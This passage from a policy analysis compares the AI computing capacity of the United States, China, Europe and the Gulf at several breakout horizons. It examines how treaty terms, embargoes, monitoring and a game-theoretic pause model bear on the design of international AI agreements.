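The explanation is almost certainly that TRG added planned sites to existing ones. It used Epoch AI's list of AI supercomputers, and the Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* splits the same list into the two groups. An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ 16-bit operations a second, which allows a conversion of the Federal Reserve's figures:

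| | Existing in July 2025 | With plans through 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.4 million | 41 million |
| European Union | 85,000 | 2.6 million |
| Rest of the world, without China | 197,000 | 32 million |

TRG's American total, 39.7 million, matches the second column. In the first column, the countries outside the United States, the EU and China together have less than 1% of TRG's figure for the UAE alone. The list covers only 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, but scaling it up would still give those countries only 1 to 2 million in total.

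In TRG's numbers, each planned gigawatt in the UAE provides about three times as much computing as a gigawatt in France, presumably because the UAE figure is based on better chips that do not exist yet. Nearly nine tenths of the EU's planned capacity arrives in a single step in 2028, so a delay to one project could remove most of it. China's total looks small because the list includes only the Chinese systems that Epoch AI could verify. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a paper by the dataset's creators, gave China 15% of the capacity that existed in early 2025 and ranked it second.

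### Four places at four horizons

The next table ranks the four places by how much frontier AI each could build if it broke out in January 2027 with the trade rules of December 2026 still in force. Under those rules, the United States can buy whatever Asian factories will sell it, Europe can buy American chips, and the Gulf can buy them under licence. China can import older lithography machines but few chips. The ranks depend mainly on computing power, and on researchers where computing power is close.

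| | Six months | Two years | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1st: installed chips | 1st: chip output | 1st: electricity | 1st: chip plants and lithography machines |
| China | 2nd: installed chips | 2nd: high-bandwidth memory | 2nd or 3rd: chip plants | 2nd: lithography machines |
| Europe | 3rd: installed chips | 3rd: grid connections | 2nd or 3rd: grid connections | 3rd: chip plants |
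| Gulf | 4th: installed chips | 4th: chip licences | 4th: researchers | 4th: imported chips |

At six months, the ranking follows the number of AI chips already installed: about 40 million H100-equivalents in the United States, 3 million in China, 2 million in Europe and under half a million in the Gulf. The figures for China and Europe are close enough that uncertainty about smuggling could reverse their order. China would probably still do better than Europe, because its government can redirect chips that Chinese companies own and it has far more people who have trained large models.

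Over two years the United States pulls further ahead. If its chip deliveries stay at the 2026 level of 27 million a year, it will have 94 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2028. China would have about 5.5 million, assuming Huawei makes 1 million a year and other Chinese designers make another 250,000.

Europe could come close to China by then. An 8% share in 2028 would mean roughly 10 gigawatts, five times what Europe has now. That looks too optimistic given how slowly European grids add connections. With half that power, Europe could run 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The Gulf could reach about 2.8 million if the UAE received its full 500,000 Blackwells in both years, but the UAE's own company would run only a fifth of those chips.

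The five-year comparison has to rely on forecasts of electrical power. Europe 2031 projects about 370 gigawatts of AI computing worldwide by 2031, with a little under 70% in the United States, 15% in China and just over 5% in Europe. The United States would have about 12 times Europe's power capacity and nearly five times China's. But Chinese chips need about two and a half times as much power for the same computing. Adjusted for that, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing as China, and China and Europe would be almost level.

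The Gulf has announced projects totaling 8.5 gigawatts, with 5 in the UAE and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia. Even if every project opened on time, the Gulf would have less than half of Europe's total. Its shortage of researchers would also matter more by then, because it would have millions of chips but few people able to train frontier models on them. It could hire foreigners, but an agreement that punished people for joining a breakout would make that harder, and AI that could do research would make it less necessary.

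Ten-year ranks are mostly judgement. The United States has the largest stock, the best chip designers and priority access to allied factories. China has abundant electricity, many researchers and a growing but incomplete chip industry. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) warns that American debates concentrate on chips, models and cloud computing, where the United States is strong. Raw materials, energy and equipment matter more over a decade, and China does better in those.

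### If every state loses its imports

The baseline overrates Europe and the Gulf. Both depend on American chips, and either would almost automatically face an American embargo if it broke an agreement that Washington supported. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a treaty that would bar states without certified AI regulation from importing advanced chips. He argues that this would be easier to enforce than nuclear export controls, because each controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies.

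If each of the four in turn lost all imports on the day it broke out, their order would not change for at least five years, but the gaps between them would. The United States would have its 40 million H100-equivalents and almost no new ones at first, because its plants can make logic but very little high-bandwidth memory. China would keep adding about 1.25 million a year. If no chips wore out, the American lead over China would shrink from 13-fold to 7-fold after two years and to about 4-fold after five.

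China could pass the United States by the tenth year. If chips last six years, all of the original American stock will have failed, while China will have about 7.5 million chips made in the previous six years. To match that, the United States would have to make about 500,000 chips like Nvidia's Blackwell and 4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory each year.

The United States would have several years to prepare, though, and that amount of logic is modest for a country with an advanced TSMC plant in Arizona. It could also use ordinary memory for some chips, as Huawei does, and Micron could move its production of high-bandwidth memory there.

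American chipmakers also depend on China for materials. China supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials they buy and has about 90% of the rare earths they need, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) concludes that American self-sufficiency in chips is unrealistic, but that mineral reserves and approved second suppliers could greatly reduce China's leverage. The United States would therefore probably still rank first after ten years, provided it had built up such reserves before the breakout.

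Europe would stay third. It has ASML and some chip plants to build on, but ASML needs parts from thousands of suppliers, many of them abroad. The Gulf would have no way to replace its chips as they failed.

### If Taiwan stops making chips

A war or blockade could stop Taiwan's chip output even if no one had broken an agreement. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks. It based the estimate on input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. It used them to trace chips into the products that contain them and to model both a Taiwan shock and a wider separation of the two economies.

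The figure describes damage to the whole economy, so it is a poor guide to the effect on AI. Most of Taiwan's AI chips go to the United States, while Huawei now gets its logic dies mainly from SMIC on the Chinese mainland. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war would do less harm to Chinese chip production, because that production would be hard to stop without bombing the plants. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* also treats a conflict as a threat to the American AI industry.

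Both findings can be true. China builds much of the world's electronics, so it would lose more factory output and income, while the United States would lose more AI computing. In a two-year breakout, the lost computing would matter more. Over ten years, China's economic losses could also slow its chip industry by leaving less money for new plants.

Without Taiwan, the American lead over China after two years would fall from 17-fold to a little over 7-fold. That lead would be slightly larger than under a complete embargo because South Korea could still supply memory. American companies could combine that memory with logic chips made in Arizona and have Intel or Amkor package them. If the war also cut off South Korea, the lead would be almost the same as under a complete embargo.

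Europe and the Gulf would fall furthest short of their plans. Nearly all their growth depends on new chips, and the United States would probably keep the few that Arizona could make. Europe would be left with about 2 million H100-equivalents, and China's second place would be secure. China might also capture some of TSMC's knowledge, but *Taiwan war timelines* says it probably could not win the cooperation of TSMC's engineers.

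### If China's lithography effort succeeds

Chinese EUV machines would change nothing in the first two years of a breakout and very little in the first five. Even if China makes its first working chips with them in 2028, ASML's history suggests that mass production would not begin until around 2033, a year after a five-year breakout ends.

At ten years, Chinese EUV machines could have a large effect. If China built 20 in 2033 and raised annual output by 20 each year, it would have 200 by the end of 2036. At the speed Patel assumes for existing machines, those could make about 59 gigawatts of chips a year. If ASML's output stayed at 110 machines a year from 2028, its customers would have about 1,400, enough for more than 400 gigawatts. In this scenario China would still have a seventh of its rivals' capacity, and many of its machines would have arrived too late to contribute much.

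That would still put China well ahead of Europe unless Europe had built its own plants. It would not by itself put China first within ten years, but it could if the United States were also under an embargo or lacked the electricity to run most of the chips it could buy.

The table compares the three changes with the baseline. The five-year entries in the first and last rows use a forecast for 2030 from Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*.

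| Assumption | American lead over China after two years | After about five years | Effect on the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 trade rules | 17-fold | 5- to 17-fold | Europe may pass China around year five |
| All imports cut off | 7-fold | 4-fold | China may pass the United States by year ten |
| No output from Taiwan | Just over 7-fold | At least 4-fold | China is securely second |
| Chinese EUV in mass production by 2033 | 17-fold | 5- to 17-fold | China is securely second at year ten |

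The United States ranks first in every case for at least five years. Its rank at ten years depends on whether its allies still supply it or it has replaced them in time. The Gulf ranks fourth in every case here. China and Europe are harder to rank at five years, and their order depends mainly on how quickly Chinese companies can expand memory and logic chip production.

### Does China gain with time?

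Under present trade rules, a longer breakout puts China at a greater disadvantage over the first two years, even though it builds power stations and factories quickly. China starts 13-fold behind the United States and would be about 17-fold behind at the end of 2028, even if American chip deliveries stopped growing. McGuire's forecast of new production shows the same trend. In his aggressive case for Huawei, the computing power it produces falls from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, although the number of chips it makes grows fivefold.

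After that, the size of the American lead depends on Chinese chip production. In Rhodium Group's model, strict enforcement against smuggling, exports and foreign rentals doubles the lead in 2027 from 6-fold to 12-fold. With the same enforcement, the lead in 2030 is 17-fold if China's chip industry expands slowly and 5-fold if it expands quickly.

If Chinese firms can rent chips from American cloud companies, the US lead over China is 7-fold in 2027 and falls to between 3- and 5-fold by 2030. But Washington could cut off access to the rented chips when China broke out, so the stricter policy is the better guide to a breakout. Under that policy, China gains on the United States by 2030 only if its chip factories do well.

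American export policy before the breakout could matter more than anything China builds. The Institute for Progress estimated that with no chip exports or smuggling, the United States would obtain 31 times as much new computing power as China in 2026. The actual figure has been close to that, about 25 times as much, counting only chips made in China. If Washington had approved the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's Blackwell, the United States would have obtained less than 4 times as much as China. In the most permissive case, China would have obtained slightly more than the United States.

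A long horizon alone does not help China, but time helps if an embargo hits the United States, or if China waits while an agreement is in force and uses the years to build memory plants and buy lithography machines.

### Could the Gulf pass Europe?

The case for the Gulf is strongest at two years. G42 and Humain have money and land, and their governments can approve a site faster than most European governments can. If Europe added nothing to its 2 gigawatts by the end of 2028 and Washington licensed every chip in the preliminary UAE agreement, the Gulf would host about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, compared with Europe's 2 million.

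Both conditions are unlikely. Europe already has gigawatts under development, and American licences have so far covered far fewer chips than the agreement would allow. By 2031 the Gulf would have to finish everything it has announced while Europe built no more than about a third of its planned additions. Chavez reports a more ambitious Humain target of 6.6 gigawatts, which would bring the Gulf's total to 11.6 gigawatts if the UAE also completed its campus, still only a little over half of what Europe plans.

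Even then, the Gulf would host more AI chips than Europe but would not necessarily be better able to break out. American companies would operate most of the UAE's chips under American inspection. G42 could buy 100,000 chips a year for itself, which would give it about 500,000 H100-equivalents over two years. Humain plans to run its own Nvidia sites, so Saudi Arabia might end up with fewer chips than the UAE but more control over them. An embargo would stop both countries from adding more chips, and neither has a company like ASML that it could use to retaliate.

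## Which horizon should an AI agreement be judged by?

If every state lost its imports, the United States would start a breakout with 13 times as much computing power as China, but China might be ahead ten years later. Negotiators would worry about Chinese factories rather than American chips if they looked only at the tenth year instead of only at the first day.

An AI agreement should be judged by a horizon at least as long as its members would take to detect a breach, decide what to do and respond. They want to stop a breakout before it succeeds, so they need to know what a state could build in that time. Longer horizons also matter because a state can prepare while it complies. If it starts a chip plant in the first year of an agreement and breaks out in the fifth, the plant may already be running.

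### How long does a response take?

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require each state to update its register of chips at least every 90 days. A state that diverted chips just after one filing could have nearly three months before the next, though inspectors or intelligence services might notice sooner. A state under suspicion would have to reply within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The treaty's executive council would then take up the case, but it would act by consensus and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could delay a finding against itself. The draft therefore allows a member to act alone as a last resort.

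Suppose members take three months to detect a breach and one month to decide how to respond. If they can switch off the offender's chips remotely, the whole response takes about four months. Scher and colleagues mention mutual kill switches as an option but do not require them, and Finke assumes states will not have them. If members instead resume their own AI development, they need about six more months to finish a new model, for a total of ten. An embargo works even more slowly. If installation takes three months, new chips provide only about a tenth of the computing in a six-month breakout even under open supply, so cutting them off would hardly affect the breakout.

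Six months is therefore a reasonable minimum if members can shut down chips, and a year is safer if they would have to restart their own programmes.

### Notice periods, target breakout times and long halts

Finke recommends four months' notice for leaving an agreement, and Scher and colleagues recommend 12. The periods differ mainly because the proposals are meant to protect different states. Finke wants a law-abiding member to be able to leave before an outside state catches up. Scher and colleagues are more worried about the state that leaves, so they want inspectors to have 12 months to remove its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently inoperable.

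MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, fabs and cloud access could deter states outside the agreement. If so, members would have less need to withdraw quickly. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Neither notice period measures how fast a cheating state could move, because it would not give notice.

Finke would also end the agreement after five years. If members had not agreed by then on when to relax the limits, they could extend it by two years or let it lapse. He points out that developers who expected it to lapse could prepare in advance. A five-year agreement therefore needs a five-year check on plants, data centres and stockpiles, even if its notice period is only four months.

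A September 2026 proposal modelled on the Iran deal would instead set a target breakout time of two to three years. The reasoning is that AI progress speeds up as models help build their successors, so any estimate of breakout time is unreliable. If the estimate is three years and the true figure is one, governments still have time to react. Members could lengthen the breakout time by deleting the newest models or reducing the number of chips, but could not recall models that developers have already published.

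Lengthening a state's breakout time by reducing its chips would take deep cuts. If a state could build dangerous AI in six months with all its chips, it would need two years with a quarter of them, provided that it got no new chips and no better algorithms. If its algorithms kept improving threefold a year, it would need only 15 months with a quarter of the chips. A two-year breakout time would then require removing about 91% of its original chips.

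Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, because nobody knows how long it will take to make superintelligent AI safe. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. The limits would have to hold for the whole halt, but a breakout could begin on any day of it, so members would still need to plan their response around a short horizon.

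Research also matters more in a long halt, because it can reduce the number of chips a project needs. If that number fell by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about two in ten years. Progress would probably be slower without growing computing power, but the falling need for chips is the main reason the draft restricts research as well as chips.

### A model in which agreements run out of time

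The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a US-China agreement that would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and include a five-year pause starting in 2035. Gan built a model to test whether such a pause could hold.

In Gan's model, a leading country pauses and a follower is six months behind. The follower can advance through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. If $G$ is the gap, $v$ the speed of the follower's own research and $\delta$ the share that diffusion closes each month, a follower with constant research speed catches a halted leader after

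$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{v}\right)$$

months. When diffusion supplies four fifths of the follower's progress at the start, $T$ is twice the original lead. Gan's full calibration gives the same result, so the follower needs 12 months to close a six-month gap.

Chips keep arriving during the pause, so computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling computing power doubles research speed, so a follower that cheats later needs less time to catch up.

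Gan then asks whether both countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out unanswered, 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. With an average of $m$ detections a month and a breakout that takes $w$ months, the cheat escapes with probability $e^{-mw}$. Complying pays at least as well as cheating if that probability is no more than 68%, which requires

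$$m \geq \frac{0.383}{w}.$$

Monitoring with a detection rate of $m$ per month costs each country $27m$, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. They will therefore accept a rate of at most 0.056 per month, which deters a breakout only if the breakout takes at least 6.89 months. The table shows what happens as the follower's catch-up time falls.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Average months to detection that would just deter it | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs (racing pays 1.0) |
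|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 27 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 19 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15 | 0.70 |

Cooperation is supportable through month 18.9 of the planned 36, meaning that both countries can prefer it to racing or cheating until then. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needed two months to restart, the period would end at month 10.9. Requiring the follower to match the leader's safety research would make cooperation more valuable and extend the period to month 25.5.

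Rivals with similar computing power have much less time. If the follower matches the leader's computing power but its AI still lags by six months, then when the pause begins it needs only 4.4 months to catch up. An agreement between them could not begin at Gan's baseline monitoring cost, though it could at half that cost.

China is between these cases. It will have about 7.5% as much AI computing power as the United States at the end of 2026. In Gan's baseline, the follower does research at a speed that would require only 1.7% of the leader's computing power. In a variant close to China's actual ratio, the follower catches up in 9.1 months, and cooperation can be supported only through month 8. But that variant assumes the follower's computing power doubles every six months. Without imports, China's would take more than two years to double, so its catch-up time would shrink much more slowly.

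### How far to trust the dates

Gan's calibration is illustrative, and he says some of the payoffs are not based on evidence. The dates also depend on choices that have little to do with chips. For example, he assumes the leader would always need 12 months to break out. If that time also shrinks as chips accumulate, cooperation is supportable only through month 12.4.

In the main model, a breakout succeeds when the follower passes the leader's frozen position. But if the follower cheated from the first day and the leader waited out all 36 months, the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. If only that milestone mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive.

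Deterring a breakout also takes less monitoring than stopping one. At the minimum level of monitoring needed for deterrence, a state that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing this to 10% for a 12-month breakout would take a detection rate of 0.19 per month, about three and a half times the most that the countries in Gan's model would pay for.

The threat to restart might not be believable either. When Gan uses the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race at the start of the pause is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout. Safety research gradually makes restarting less dangerous, and cooperation can then be supported only from month 6.1 to 10.4.

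The exact dates therefore deserve little confidence. The shrinking response time is a more reliable result, but it depends on computing power continuing to grow during the pause. Gan assumes this growth, which an agreement could slow or stop.

### How an agreement's terms change the limit

An agreement can change which input limits a breakout before the breakout even starts.

| Terms | Limit at six months | Limit at two years | Limit at five to ten years |
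|---|---|---|---|
| Members count chips, and production continues | Chips accumulated before the breakout | Chip output | New plants, lithography machines or electricity |
| Production stops, and existing chips stay | Chips that still work | Idle plants | The condition of those plants and the engineers to run them |
| Members remove chips, and plants stay | Hidden chips | Output of existing plants | New plants and lithography machines |
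| Members remove chips and plants | Hidden chips | Hidden chips | Toolmaking and engineers |

If chip production continues, each year of compliance adds to a country's stock of chips. At its 2026 rate of deliveries, the United States would go from 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 121 million at the end of 2029, so a six-month breakout would start with three times as many chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* calls this build-up "dry tinder" and warns that it could make AI progress faster and more dangerous after a badly run pause. China's stock could also grow faster than now, because the draft by Scher and colleagues presumes approval for chip sales between members.

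Inspectors would have to follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre and check how its owner used it. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that this tracking is feasible because few companies make advanced logic, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and EUV machines, and that nobody could build a secret plant for frontier AI chips today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes inspecting known plants to confirm their declared capacity and look for unauthorised production. Inspectors would also need to count stockpiled parts such as HBM.

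A cap on chip production would slow the build-up. Scher and colleagues' draft allows a cap high enough to cover replacements and modest growth. If chips last six years, replacing the world's roughly 55 million H100-equivalents would take about 9 million a year, or a quarter of 2026 output. If they last three years, replacements would take half of that output.

Under Gan's formula for two equal rivals, cooperation can be sustained through month 12.4 if a 12-month lead is decisive and computing power doubles every six months. If a cap slowed doubling to every three years, with his other assumptions unchanged, cooperation could last until about month 60, long enough for a five-year pause. But plants running below capacity could return to full output after a breakout, so a cap protects members less over a two-year horizon than over a six-month one.

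If production stops, the stock shrinks as chips wear out. Most chips are new, so the decline would start slowly and then speed up. Suppose production stopped at the end of 2026 and every chip lasted exactly six years. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold before 2026 would be gone by the end of 2031, and the other 35 million would fail during 2032. A state that began a six-month breakout in 2030 would still have most of these chips, but in 2033 it would have none.

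Idle plants would then matter most. If engineers had kept a plant in working order, the first new chips could be running about eight months after it restarted. That would leave 16 months of output in a two-year breakout. Members would have to decide whether to permit maintenance, spare parts and trial runs, all of which shorten the restart.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests using satellite images and electricity monitoring to verify that a plant has shut down. Those methods suit a plant that closes completely, but many plants would keep making chips for phones and computers. Inspectors would have to go inside to see which designs those plants were producing. Scher and colleagues note that large amounts of HBM and specialised circuits for matrix arithmetic distinguish today's AI chips. A check for HBM alone would miss the half of Huawei's 2026 chips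 that use low-power memory.

If an agreement removes a state's chips, the state is limited by the plants that can make new ones. With supplies from Asia, the United States could replace 40 million H100-equivalents in about 18 months at its 2026 rate of deliveries. China would need about 2.4 years to replace its 3 million from its own plants. If members dismantled the chip supply chain too, Scher and colleagues think a breakout might take a decade or more. They decided against this because they expect monitoring to work, and because doing so would also end the safe use of existing AI.

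Inspectors could watch declared chips being destroyed, but hidden chips would be a bigger problem than under the other terms. A secret stock of 100,000 H100-equivalents would add about 3% to China's present total, but it would be a large advantage if nobody else had any. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. Within 12 days, a site with 1,000 could exceed the draft's training limit of $10^{24}$ operations.

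### Each side has a convenient horizon

American and Chinese negotiators could support different demands with accurate numbers by choosing different horizons. The Americans would have reason to emphasise ten years, when China's electricity, researchers and growing chip industry look most threatening. That horizon supports limits on Chinese plants and lithography machines but not on chips already in American data centres. The Chinese would have reason to emphasise six months or two years, when the American lead is 13- to 17-fold under present trade rules, and to demand cuts in installed chips.

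They could also disagree about what counts as a successful breakout. In Gan's example, the follower could argue that only finishing first matters, which would make its own breakout look harmless. The leader could reply that even a temporary lead is dangerous. Choosing a horizon would not settle that dispute, because the two sides would still be measuring progress towards different goals.

One-sided terms could weaken the agreement for everyone. If Gan's follower expects 45% of strategic control instead of half, it gains less from cooperating and more from cheating, and cooperation is supportable only through month 10.8. So the leader has an interest in terms the follower considers fair.

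A single horizon gives an agreement a clear standard, as the one-year margin did in the Iran deal, but a state can build up whatever that standard leaves out. If members judged only six-month capacity, a state could finish clean rooms and stockpile lithography machines without appearing more dangerous. If they judged only ten-year capacity, it could double its installed chips with little effect on its assessed capacity, because most of those chips would wear out within the ten years.

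Reporting several horizons would expose both kinds of preparation. But each government could then quote the figure it preferred, and members would not know when they had to act.

The better choice is to fix one horizon for the response and use the others to set limits on preparation. Members could base the response horizon on how long they need to detect a breakout and decide how to respond, and require more inspections or fewer running chips whenever a state could break out sooner than that. The two-year figure could guide limits on chip output and stockpiles, and the five- and ten-year figures limits on new plants and sales of lithography machines. The United States would then have to accept limits on the chips it has already installed, and China would have to accept limits on the factories it builds in the future.

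Even a fixed response horizon would need regular revision. In Gan's example, a one-year deadline for detecting and answering a breakout is adequate on the first day of the pause. A year later, the follower could catch up in 8.61 months, so inspectors who found the breakout after ten months would meet the deadline and still be too late.
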